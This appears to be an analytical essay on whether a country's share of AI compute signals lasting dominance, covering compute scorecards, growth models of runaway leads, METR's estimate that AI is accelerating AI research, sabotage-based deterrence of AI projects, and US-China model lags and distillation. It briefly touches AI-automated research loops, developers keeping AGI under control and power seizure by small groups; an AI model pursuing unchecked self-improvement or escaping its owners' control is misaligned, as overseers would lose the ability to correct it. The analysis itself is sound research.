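Serving customers isn't quite like the welfare costs that Beckley subtracts, because customers pay for the chips and a government could order companies to cut them off in an emergency. Fisunoglu and colleagues raise a similar objection to subtracting the cost of subsistence from GDP. North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam, but it mobilized its resources very well.

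National averages of how well chips are used would also mislead, as GDP per head does. A Chinese developer could use its chips very well while half-empty computing centres run by local governments lowered the country's average. The developer would matter more than those centres for the next frontier model.

### AI scorecards

Consultancies have instead combined compute with many other variables. BCG (2026), a Boston Consulting Group study, scores countries on 19 variables in six groups: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. On most variables, the top country scores 1 and the others score a proportional fraction. A country's score for each group is usually the average of its scores on the variables in that group.

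BCG found that the United States had kept its lead, mainly because of talent and capital, and that China was closing the gap in compute. In 2024, it had described only the performance of the two countries' AI models as effectively equal.

The claim that China is gaining in compute is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that China's owner share was falling, and BCG's way of measuring compute may explain why. BCG's first variable is the capacity of all data centres in gigawatts, including those that do no AI work. The United States had more than 50 GW at the end of 2025 and China had 31 GW, so China scores at most 0.62. The second variable is legal access to leading chips, scored 1 for countries facing no formal barriers and 0.75 or 0.5 for those under export controls.

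If China gets 0.5 for access, its compute score is

$$\frac{0.62 + 0.50}{2} = 0.56$$

The United States scores 1, so it appears to lead China by 1.8 to 1. But a footnote in the same study cites the research firm Exponential View's estimate that the United States has 8 times as much AI compute as China. Using that figure instead of gigawatts would cut China's score to about 0.31. The access variable also produces strange results. A country with no data centres but no barriers to buying chips would score 0.5, almost as high as China's original score.

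BCG says it used total capacity because internationally comparable data on AI compute aren't publicly available. Existing estimates of AI compute are rough, but they seem better than a precise figure for total capacity because AI compute is the relevant quantity.

BCG's methodology describes a score for each group but no overall total. Adding the group scores shows how easily a scorecard can make countries look equal despite a wide gap in compute. In the table, China's compute score comes from the calculation above, and the scores in the other five rows are invented.

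| Group | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Capital | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Talent | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Intellectual property | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Data | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Average** | **0.77** | **0.76** |

The two countries have equal scores. Scoring compute by the 8 to 1 estimate alone would give China 0.125 in the first row and an average of 0.69, only 10% behind. Giving compute half the total weight instead of a sixth would then put the United States ahead by 0.86 to 0.46. The data give no basis for choosing between these weights. CINC weights its six resources equally, and according to Fisunoglu and colleagues, changing the weights makes no meaningful difference, but that can't be true of every pair of countries when their strengths differ this much.

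An average also lets a surplus of one input offset a shortage of another, but cheap electricity doesn't help a developer that has no chips. Multiplying the six scores and taking the sixth root would penalize shortages more heavily. With China's compute score at 0.125, this method would give 0.70 for the United States and 0.55 for China.

Scorecards measure some things that a chip count misses. BCG reported that in May 2026 China's top model cost $1.71 per million tokens, compared with $11.25 for the leading American model, and projected that China would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. These figures suggest that a country can spread AI widely through its economy with a small share of the chips. They aren't evidence that China has half the world's compute, because a token from a small, cheap model takes much less computing than one from a large model.

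A scorecard is close to useless, though, for noticing that one country is pulling away in compute. If the compute gap in the example grew from 8:1 to 80:1 and nothing else changed, China's average would fall only from 0.69 to 0.67.

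## Models of when a compute lead becomes lasting dominance

The older indices compare countries' resources at a single date. To judge whether a lead will last, researchers need a model of how it changes over time, including whether being ahead helps a country grow faster than its rivals. Tom Davidson of Forethought and Tobias Sytsma of RAND have each published such a model. Davidson measures a country's lead by its economic output. Sytsma models several linked gaps between two rivals, only one of which is in AI hardware.

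### Growth that speeds up with size

If two economies both grow at 3% a year, one that starts with 60% of their combined output still has 60% a century later. In Davidson's Forethought essay, a lead widens because an economy's growth rate rises with its size:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = kY^2 \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $Y_0$ is initial output and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate is $kY$, so an economy with 60 units of output might grow at 3% a year while one with 40 units grows at 2%. The table shows these two economies over time.

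| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

An observer could easily mistake the change for ordinary variation during the first twenty years. The formula gives infinite output soon after year 33, so it can only describe the period before resources or new inventions run out.

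Davidson expects such growth because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI and capable robots it could. Those workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

### Trade, copying and space

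Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each member. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all other countries traded freely with one another, they would act as a single economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

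He thinks the United States could reach that level by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current 25% share would be 200%. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output.

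Hosting 75% of the world's AI compute doesn't meet this condition, because the threshold applies to total output, and most output still comes from people, machines and land outside the United States.

No country makes everything it needs. Chip factories, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson considers a case in which an end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The United States would keep its majority share, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a gradual separation is more plausible, or a trade deal in which the United States uses the threat of separation to get favourable terms.

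Davidson takes more seriously the possibility that other countries could catch up by copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology already invented elsewhere. Foreign developers can train their models on the answers of an American model they pay to use, and foreign engineers can take apart an American robot to learn how to build one. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer at first but give it a larger share of world output later. Davidson can imagine a small group doing this after seizing power, or the United States and its allies doing it to authoritarian states by extending current export controls.

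Other researchers think he overestimates how quickly followers could copy the leader's technology. If AI made that technology advance at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers abroad might need months to work out how a new product was made, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. But followers would also have AI, possibly rented from American companies competing for customers, and it would speed up their copying. Much of this disagreement is about how good the followers' AI would be.

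Partners in a bloc may also have reason to distrust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to join the 51. Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing for a single country, because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of the energy in space, which wouldn't increase its share but could keep it from shrinking. Without that claim, other countries could eventually catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. If the leader already held most of the solar system's energy, matching its technology would not be enough to match its output.

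Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would need more physical capital than everyone else, whose stock he puts at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But he estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would need almost nine years, which gives competitors and governments plenty of time to respond. He now thinks a faster expansion is more plausible than he did at first.

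### RAND's model

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would keep widening without further help until the follower has no realistic policy for catching up. He calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage.

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the blocs are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. They cover the quality of AI technology ($\Delta x$), how widely each economy uses AI ($\Delta z$), hardware capacity ($\Delta h$) and income ($\Delta y$). Once any initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

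$$\frac{d\Delta x}{dt} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta z}{dt} = \rho\, \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = \mu\, \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

Each $\lambda$ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. At $\lambda_x = -0.14$, followers copy fast enough to halve the technology gap in about five years. A positive $\lambda_x$ means better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which Sytsma likens to an "intelligence explosion". The other parameters link the gaps. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it ($\beta$), and better AI encourages wider use ($\rho$). A shortage of hardware holds back use ($\tau$), while higher income pays for more hardware ($\mu$).

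If hardware isn't scarce, the gaps close when both of these conditions hold:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

Suppose that $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years. Their product is 0.04. If $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the advantage grows forever, even though followers copy just as fast as before.

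When hardware is scarce, a lead can also last because the leader spends its extra income on chips. If investment responds quickly to profits, the condition for this is

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

Sytsma sets the range of $\mu$ to match annual AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP. The table shows how slow copying must be for the lead to last, based on his condition with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\lambda_h = -0.2$, both within his ranges.

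| Spending on AI infrastructure | The lead lasts if technology gaps take longer than this to halve |
|---|---|
| 1% of GDP | 26 years |
| 2% of GDP | 12 years |
| 5% of GDP | 4 years |
| 10% of GDP | 1.4 years |

Companies and governments are putting nearly $1 trillion into data centres in 2026, about 1% of world output. The largest American technology companies are spending $670 billion, about 2% of American output. At those rates, reinvestment alone would make a lead permanent only if rivals were very slow to copy. With spending on the scale of a war economy, a lead could become permanent even if rivals copied faster. However, nobody has measured $\beta$, and a different value would move all of these thresholds.

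Compute plays a limited role in the model. Hardware limits how widely a bloc can use AI, but Sytsma leaves out its direct effect on the quality of AI because he couldn't separate that from the other effects. The limit applies only when the leader's advantage in use exceeds its advantage in hardware. If the hardware gap is 9 to 1, the leader would need to be about nine times ahead in use before more chips made any difference to its technology. American companies are short of chips now, but the model compares ratios, so a shortage that affects both sides equally has no effect in the model.

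### What the simulations found

Since the true values are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each. The leader's head start ranged from three months to two years. In 21% of the runs, the gap was the kind that eventually closes. In 28%, it kept widening, but so slowly that the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower after twenty years. In the other 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower.

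These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. He let $\lambda_x$ vary from −0.3 to 0.5, so the technology gap reinforced itself in five-eighths of the draws, or about 2,500 runs. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps, which means a hundredfold gap appeared in about 78% of the self-reinforcing runs and about 5% of the others. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 10% chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% instead of 51%.

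The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader:

$$\lambda_x \approx 0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.5$$

The 1.4 is the current annual growth in the logarithm of software efficiency. This step looks mistaken because it calculates a constant difference between two growth rates, but in the model $\lambda_x$ multiplies the gap, so the leader's growth advantage increases with the gap. Starting from a gap of 0.5, a constant difference of 0.5 a year would produce a lead of about 245 to 1 after ten years, while using 0.5 as $\lambda_x$ would produce a lead of more than $10^{32}$ to 1. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the lead would level off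 at a very large but finite size.

He also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The table shows how often the strongest version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

| Follower's policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the leader's hardware and slow its research | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limit the spread of the leader's AI in other markets | 0.8% | 19.3% |

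In the simulations, acting earlier generally helped more than acting more forcefully. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have to find a way to cut off the leader's supplies. At present the leader, the United States, restricts China's access to chips. China's licensing of rare earths is the closest current measure to the policy that worked best.

The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task and that its owners can keep it under control. An appendix relaxes the assumption about workers and finds that lasting dominance is still possible, though it could emerge faster or slower.

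### A second Great Divergence

In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI could cause another Great Divergence, as historians call the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council left AGI mostly outside the scope of its analysis, so its paper has little bearing on Davidson's and Sytsma's scenarios. It did collect forecasts that AI will raise GDP by about 1% to 45%, mostly over roughly a decade.

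Even the high forecasts imply a modest change in world shares. If the United States started with 25% of world output and AI raised output only there, a 7% increase would lift the American share to 26.3%, and a 45% increase would lift it to 32.6%. To reach half of world output, the United States would have to triple its output while output elsewhere stayed the same.

The economists also cite Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy would grow by 45% a year if AI could do every human task. At that rate, output would triple in three years. Hegemony therefore depends far more on whether AI gives a one-time boost or a permanently higher growth rate than on the exact size of the boost.

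The paper's comparison of countries shows a large US lead in compute and investment, but not in model performance or use. It puts the US share of the world's AI compute at 74%, a figure from the old Epoch AI dataset, which covered 10 to 20% of the world total. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. But the paper describes the performance gap between countries' best models as "relatively small". The United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024.

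### Feedback into AI research

Sytsma's results depend mostly on whether AI speeds up AI research. Compute contributes to that by letting researchers run experiments and AI systems that write code or suggest new methods. Better methods then let researchers do more with the same chips.

A simple equation of the kind that economists use for research shows when this feedback would run away. Let $A$ be the efficiency of a country's AI software and $C$ its compute, so that $AC$ is the amount of research its AI can do:

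$$\text{growth rate of } A = \frac{(AC)^p}{A^q}$$

The exponent $p$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $q$ measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If two countries start with equally good software but the leader has nine times as much compute, and $p$ is 0.5, the leader's software at first improves three times as fast. If $q$ is 1, progress gets harder quickly enough that the leader's software ends up nine times as efficient as the follower's, and the ratio stays there. If $q$ is 0.4, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and the ratio grows without limit. In both cases, the lead would be smaller if the follower copied the leader's software.

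Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR points out that speeding up researchers doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs compute as well as labour. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher works only twice as fast. More AI labour also doesn't help much when everyone is waiting for chips to run experiments. This bottleneck makes a runaway lead less likely, but it also makes a large stock of chips more valuable, because the country with more chips can run more experiments.

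The best evidence that the feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The measured increase on an index of benchmark scores was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is very unsure of that figure.

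Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A count of the leading developer's chips would therefore have missed the reasons its progress doubled.

The estimate has important weaknesses. It falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks others could copy some of what it has learned, and that companies will guard their methods without being told to. METR judged it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks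 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

There is also some evidence on the other side. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, but points out that such tests are narrow. In two cases it describes, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the main question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the paper's authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

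These findings are compatible because METR studied people working with AI, while the two case studies had AI work on its own. Research can speed up a great deal while humans still choose the questions, and Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks indicates how much work there is besides coding. The case studies suggest that a fully automated feedback loop is further off than METR's estimate alone implies, but two papers are a very small sample.

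Even a real doubling of speed would strengthen a country's position only if its rivals didn't get the same help. If American developers made two years of progress every year and Chinese developers made one, the American lead would grow by a year of ordinary progress annually, but it would hardly grow if Chinese developers had tools that were nearly as good. METR studied only one American company, so its study can't show whether Chinese developers get similar help.

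### Diffusion through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the race to invent new technology gets too much attention. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers change the balance of power as the whole economy slowly adopts them. A country gains most if it has many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to new uses, even if another country makes the most famous breakthroughs.

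Ding's historical cases support this. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, in Ding's account because it spread machine tools and mass production through many industries. A century later Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It didn't, because American companies used computers more widely. The Japanese case is especially relevant here because Japan's lead in making chips was one of the main reasons for that expectation.

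Wider adoption of AI can outweigh better quality. If the best AI doubles the productivity of firms that use it, and those firms make up 20% of a country's economy, the country's output rises by 20%. If a rival's AI raises productivity by only 60%, but firms making up half of its economy use it, the rival's output rises by 30%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. A hospital has to redesign how its staff work, decide who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy regulators before a better model can help it treat more patients. Doubling the country's compute wouldn't make any of these steps twice as fast.

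If they are right, a lead in capability could last for years without giving the leader much economic power, and rivals would have that time to catch up. Slow adoption would also weaken Sytsma's reinvestment loop, because a country that earns little from AI has little extra income to spend on chips. The White House economists offer some support for this view, noting that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

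One good reply is that capable AI agents, unlike earlier technologies, could help install themselves by doing much of the work of adapting software and training staff. Another is that military power may not need broad adoption. A government that used AI to break into a rival's command networks would gain an advantage even if its own hospitals and factories had barely adopted AI. Ding's cases are about long-run economic leadership, so they are better evidence against Davidson's route to dominance than against a sudden military one.

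### How rivals could respond

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang focus on force, which both economic models leave out. They argue that a state will use sabotage, if it can, to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. The state might start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack the power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

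The proposal has a strong practical basis because the largest AI sites cover huge areas, draw as much power as a city and appear in satellite photographs. A country with most of the world's compute might therefore be vulnerable if it kept much of that compute in a few dozen places. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making the arrangement more stable by building data centres away from cities and stating clearly which projects would provoke an attack.

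A rival may not know when to act. A research team can make a decisive improvement in an ordinary office, which is much harder to detect than a nuclear launch. If most of Anthropic's acceleration came from something other than extra training compute, a rival watching its data centres could have missed it. A developer can also copy its model's weights to another site before an attack. And bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent, so the leader might doubt that its rival would attack.

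Sytsma's simulations also suggest that followers do best when they act before the gap has grown, but at that point they can't tell whether the lead will last. A nervous government would therefore have reason to sabotage a project that would never have given anyone dominance.

Rivals can also combine peacefully. In Davidson's growth equation, a country with 40% of world output outgrows each of three countries with 20% if they stay separate. If the three trade as one economy, they have 60% and outgrow the leader. They could also withhold something the leader needs, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines. The coalition is harder to hold together if the leader can offer each member cheap access to its AI.

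### When a compute share would signal danger

A country's large share of world compute would signal coming hegemony only if compute were the scarce input, so that more chips brought better or more useful AI. The resulting lead would also have to reinforce itself faster than rivals could copy it. The country would have to put its AI to work quickly in its economy or armed forces, and keep much of the benefit instead of selling it to everyone. Its rivals would have to be unable to rent enough compute, join forces or credibly threaten sabotage.

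The evidence for self-reinforcement is stronger than it was a year ago, but it comes mainly from one company. Chips are scarce, so a compute lead probably helps with research. The condition that the leader keeps the benefits to itself looks weakest at present. American companies sell access to their models in most of the world, and the export controls are meant to slow China, not to stop Germany or Japan from growing with American AI. A share held by a bloc of allies also means something different from the same share under one government, because the allies could refuse to cooperate.

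These conditions can change while the compute share stays the same. If the United States kept 75% of the world's compute but stopped selling its best models abroad, copying them would become harder and the risk of hegemony would rise. If Chinese developers learned to automate research with the chips they have, the United States could keep its 75% share and still lose its lead.

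## What compute advantages have bought so far

The United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, but its best AI models are only months ahead. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

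If compute alone determined the quality of a country's models, the lag would be much longer. A follower has as much compute today as the leader had some time ago. How long ago depends on the compute gap $R$ and on the factor $g$ by which the leader's compute grows each year:

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If compute triples every year, a 9 to 1 gap would mean a lag of two years. At 5 to 1, the narrowest gap in ChinaTalk's range for chips inside China, the lag would still be about 18 months. The average measured lag is less than half of that, so Chinese developers must get a good deal of capability from something other than their own chips. It is also unclear how much of the American lead comes from chips, because American companies have more private investment too.

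### The lag in months

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI's result is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores and included two whose questions aren't public.

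Later Chinese models did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with leading closed ones on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found lags of four and five months. In 2025, the lag was between six and ten months.

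In July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) measured the model's lag behind the US frontier on two indices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and got very different results.

| Chinese model | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | 8 |
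| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |

The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Moonshot seems to have concentrated on. Epoch AI's index also accounts for each test's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch's index is probably the better guide to general ability, and the Artificial Analysis index is probably the better guide to everyday usefulness. A developer that wants to sell coding tools may not care that its model is months behind in research mathematics.

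All of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. If the trend in Epoch AI's index continues, they would do so in March 2027, a lag of 11 months. This lag is longer than the others because Mythos Preview was a large step up and Chinese scores on the index have been rising more slowly than American ones. Neither kind of estimate includes the time that American companies use a model internally before launching it. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before launch.

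Reports from late 2026 differ on how far China trails the United States. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. A nine-month lag would clearly exceed the summer's measurements but fall well within the range since 2023. Ahmed's figure is a warning about what may happen, and testing it would require new Chinese models.

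Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* argues that the American lead in coding agents is large and isn't closing, partly because a shortage of chips slows each round of improvement in China. That is a reason to expect the lead to widen somewhat. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute disagrees, and thinks Kimi K3 overturned the conventional view that China is six to eight months behind, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

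### Percentages and full marks

The best-known figure for the gap between the top American and Chinese models is the 2.7% American lead in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg's 6% and China Daily's 3% were both called record lows even though Stanford had already reported 2.7%, so the three figures can't all be on the same scale.

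Kimi K3 scores about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 160. Epoch AI finds that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 4.5-point gap is about four months of progress. The gap is only 2.8% of Fable 5's score, but percentage differences mean little on this index because its scale has no natural zero. For example, o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, scores 136.6, only 15% behind Fable 5, which came out 21 months later.

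Scores out of 100 have a different problem, which is that they can't rise any further once a model gets nearly everything right. CAISI's statistical method shows how this hides a gap. It gives each model $i$ a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and then estimates

$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves task } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

On the scale CAISI uses to report capability, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. The resulting difference in success rates depends on how difficult the tasks are.

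| Task | DeepSeek V4 succeeds | GPT-5.5 succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 points |

CAISI's results follow this pattern. V4 was never more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems for students, but it was more than 30 points behind on two other tests. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 79% and 46%.

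Ordinary choices about how to run a test can also change scores by as much as the small gaps seen on easy tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without the prompt Z.ai recommended. That drop is roughly two to four times the gap Stanford reported between the two countries, though on different tests.

### How a follower keeps up

Distillation is the most disputed explanation for the short lag. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If it can also get the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning, its own model can learn how to reach the answers. The developer pays for the answers but not for the failed experiments and long training runs behind the stronger model.

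Those answers are cheap. At the $11.25 per million tokens that BCG reported for the leading American model, ten billion tokens would cost about $110,000, while OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025.

In September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using resellers that hid who was making them, and calls distillation the core of the companies' strategy. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) responds that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique and that the accusations are political.

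The two sides mostly disagree about whether the practice is legitimate. How much it helps is harder to determine, but billions of tokens can't replace ordinary training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion is less than a thousandth of that. Good answers to difficult questions are far more useful per token than ordinary web text, but they improve a model that already took a lot of compute to build.

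Kimi K3's uneven results fit the distillation explanation. It did well on coding, but The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. American companies block many requests for such attacks, so there may be less for a follower to copy. However, Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and GLM-5.2 lagged by only four months on UK AISI's narrower tasks, which suggests that followers can learn at least the basics. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without distilled data and publishing the difference, which nobody outside these companies has done.

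Followers also learn from other developers' research. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, an essay defending the group's scenario of an AI race, argues that algorithmic secrets leak so easily that neither the United States nor China can stay far ahead in methods. Researchers read each other's papers, change employers and study competitors' models by using them. Chinese companies share even more with each other because they publish their models' weights. A Stanford analysis covered by The Decoder lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release strong open models, and each can build on the others' best models without needing the chips that trained them.

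Efficient algorithms let a country that is behind in compute do more with the chips it has. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers focus their research on efficiency largely out of necessity. One of his examples is quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run with 4-bit weights. These weights take up a quarter of the memory of 16-bit weights, so a chip can hold a model four times as large, though the lower precision usually reduces quality somewhat.

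American developers use quantization too, and a method that makes everyone's chips twice as productive leaves the ratio between the countries unchanged. The country that is behind still benefits if the method puts a useful capability within its reach. CAISI's cost comparison suggests that any Chinese advantage in efficiency is modest. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, but its relative cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

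Chinese developers may still need American chips. Of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but US officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. DeepSeek's technical report doesn't name the training chips. If the officials are right, V4 is partly evidence of what developers can achieve with smuggled compute.

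Copying is also a poor way to take the lead, because it requires someone ahead to copy. If American companies kept their best models for internal use, Chinese developers would lose a source of training data and need more compute to make the same progress.

### Compute divided among companies and uses

A 9 to 1 national compute gap doesn't mean that any American developer has nine times as much compute as its Chinese rivals. The five best-resourced American developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used for work that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI notes that large AI models now choose the posts in Instagram feeds, and cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that about half of Meta's AI compute went to such recommendations. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business.

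AI Futures Project uses this division to explain how a country with much less compute could compete. It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced chips in 2024 and China had 15%. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world total, into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15–20% of the world total. The United States has five times as many chips as China, but its largest project has at most twice as many as China's.

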